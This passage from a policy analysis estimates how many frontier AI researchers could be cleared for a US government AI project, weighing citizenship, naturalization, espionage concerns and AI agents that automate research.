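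Location could put off more people than monitoring. The scientists of the original Manhattan Project lived at Los Alamos, cut off from the outside world. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, thought that top AI engineers told to move to rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. This seems right if the government takes over one lab and leaves its competitors alone. If it took over all the frontier labs, a startup would be much less attractive, because it couldn't afford to train a frontier model.

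Another obstacle, LawAI points out, is that many AI experts hold stock options or other equity that could create a conflict of interest if they worked for the government. They might have to sell that equity, and restrictions on later jobs could last long after they left. Federal hiring would add further delay, since even the expedited routes routinely take three to six months. The government could avoid some of these problems by giving the lab a contract and leaving its researchers on the company's payroll. LawAI recommends using contracts more often to borrow experts in a crisis, although it doubts that they would fill every gap.

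If a quarter of the clearable researchers in the middle case declined, the project would have 31 percent of the original staff. A war or a serious AI accident might make people more willing to serve, so a survey taken in ordinary times would be a poor guide to how many would decline.

### Changing the rules, or needing fewer people

Faster naturalization could make the biggest difference. If Congress gave immediate citizenship to half of the 490 non-citizens in the middle case, and officials approved them at the same 70 percent rate, the clearable share would rise from 42 to 59 percent. Naturalizing all of them would raise it to 76 percent. Both estimates are probably too high, because even as citizens, recent arrivals would have more of their lives abroad for investigators to check.

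Such a law does not look likely soon. Kraus (2025) argues in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that the administration has not treated foreign researchers as a priority. When asked about recruiting the world's best AI talent at a July 2025 event on "winning the AI race", White House science adviser Michael Kratsios largely avoided the question. Current policy may be pushing people away. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite a survey in *Superintelligence Strategy* in which 60 percent of non-citizen AI PhDs working in the US reported significant immigration difficulties, and many said these made them more likely to leave.

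Limited Access Authorizations would add very little. In a research staff of 1,000, ten of them would raise the share with some access by one percentage point.

AI agents that do research could matter far more. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that employees of frontier labs said AI had written as much as half of their lab's code by February 2025, and that they expected three-quarters by the end of that year. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a further stage in which a lab copies one AI researcher 10,000 times and the copies design their own successors without human help.

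If agents doubled what each person could do, the 417 clearable researchers could produce about as much as 834 did before. The loss from excluding the others would then look modest compared with the lab's past output, but relative to rivals it could be just as large as without agents, because a competitor that hired the excluded researchers would have agents too.

If automation meant that a lab needed only 50 people to direct its agents, it could probably find 50 who were clearable, but each would have access to far more of the work than a typical researcher has today. Hendrycks and colleagues want people to review what such agents do, and they accept that thorough review would slow the research considerably. A project short of cleared experts would be under pressure to review less.

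### The case that citizenship is a serious obstacle

Hendrycks and colleagues write that at most US AI companies "a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals", and that many others would struggle to get a clearance. They argue that removing these people all at once would send them abroad and weaken the United States, and that the government would then have to move everyone else to an isolated site to stop information from spreading. They conclude that these steps would be "ineffective, self-destructive" and more likely to provoke China into sabotaging the project.

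They give no source for the double-digit figure, but it is plausible, since in the middle case about 21 percent of the researchers were born in China and have not become US citizens. Alexandr Wang, one of the three, now runs Meta's superintelligence lab and has a commercial interest in keeping foreign staff, but he also knows more about who works at these companies than most outsiders do.

Their argument is part of a wider case against any government race for superintelligence. They would expect China to respond to such a project with espionage, cyberattacks or worse even if the workforce were fully American. A supporter of a national project could accept what they say about staffing and still think the project worthwhile.

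*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, comes close to that position. They favor preparing for a secure national effort. They say that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, which they see mainly as an espionage risk. They warn that the Chinese Communist Party uses people with family or financial ties to China, including US citizens, as sources. Acting on that warning would require stricter checks on naturalized citizens, which would push the clearable share towards the low case.

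In 2022, 38 percent of top-tier AI researchers at US organizations were originally from China, according to KrASIA. AI Frontiers cites a figure of nearly 50 percent when it suggests that background checks might be impossible to complete for a large fraction of the people a project would want. That figure assigns origin by first degree and covers researchers worldwide, including people who have never left China, so it exaggerates the problem.

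It is also uncertain how many excluded researchers would go abroad. Just Security notes that Beijing recruits actively through programs such as Qiming. Most of the Chinese-educated researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's follow-up had stayed in the United States, but they had jobs worth staying for. Being shut out of the leading labs would be a much stronger reason to leave than anything that happened between 2019 and 2025.

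### The case that it is manageable

Most writers who think the problem is manageable have a different kind of project in mind. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that American labs will come to resemble defense contractors. They would stay private, but some staff would have clearances, and the labs would have classified links to the government and an obligation to give it priority in a crisis. A lab could then keep its Chinese and Indian researchers on unclassified work. Officials have good reasons to prefer this to a direct takeover, which would raise difficult questions about pay, intellectual property and the Constitution.

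The same article explains why Beijing might also hesitate to seize its own leading labs. A nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind, even with privileged access to the state's computers. This reasoning applies at least as well to the United States, whose labs depend much more on foreigners.

The proposal in Just Security to vet staff according to their access has a precedent in the arms-export rules. Those rules allow certain transfers of military technical data if a company screens its employees for substantive contacts with particular countries instead of relying on nationality alone. But they do not open classified work to non-citizens, and the proposal is meant for labs that remain private.

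Nevo's argument is the most useful for a government project, because Nevo accepts the need for extreme security and tries to limit how many people it affects. The argument works best if the main secret is the weights, and much less well if the government also wants to protect the ideas behind the next model, since a non-citizen who invents a new training method already knows it.

The level of security a lab needs also depends on the adversary. Nevo says the highest level is necessary only against a highly capable state with its own AI project, such as China. Hendrycks and colleagues consider that level of protection implausible and would settle for stopping terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. A lab could probably meet that lower standard without a citizenship rule.

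So the two sides disagree more about what the government would try to keep secret, and from whom, than about the workforce. If it classified a few hundred jobs at a private lab, then in the middle case enough people could probably be cleared to fill them, though with some painful reshuffling of staff. If it classified everything, more than half of the research staff would still lack a clearance after a year.

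The Cairo Review expects Washington to tighten control in stages, which would give the labs time to get people cleared. It thinks outright nationalization would become a serious option only if those stages failed or a crisis struck, such as a military confrontation or a sudden Chinese breakthrough. A crisis would leave the least time for clearance investigations. In the middle case, only about 15 percent of the researchers would have access in the first weeks.
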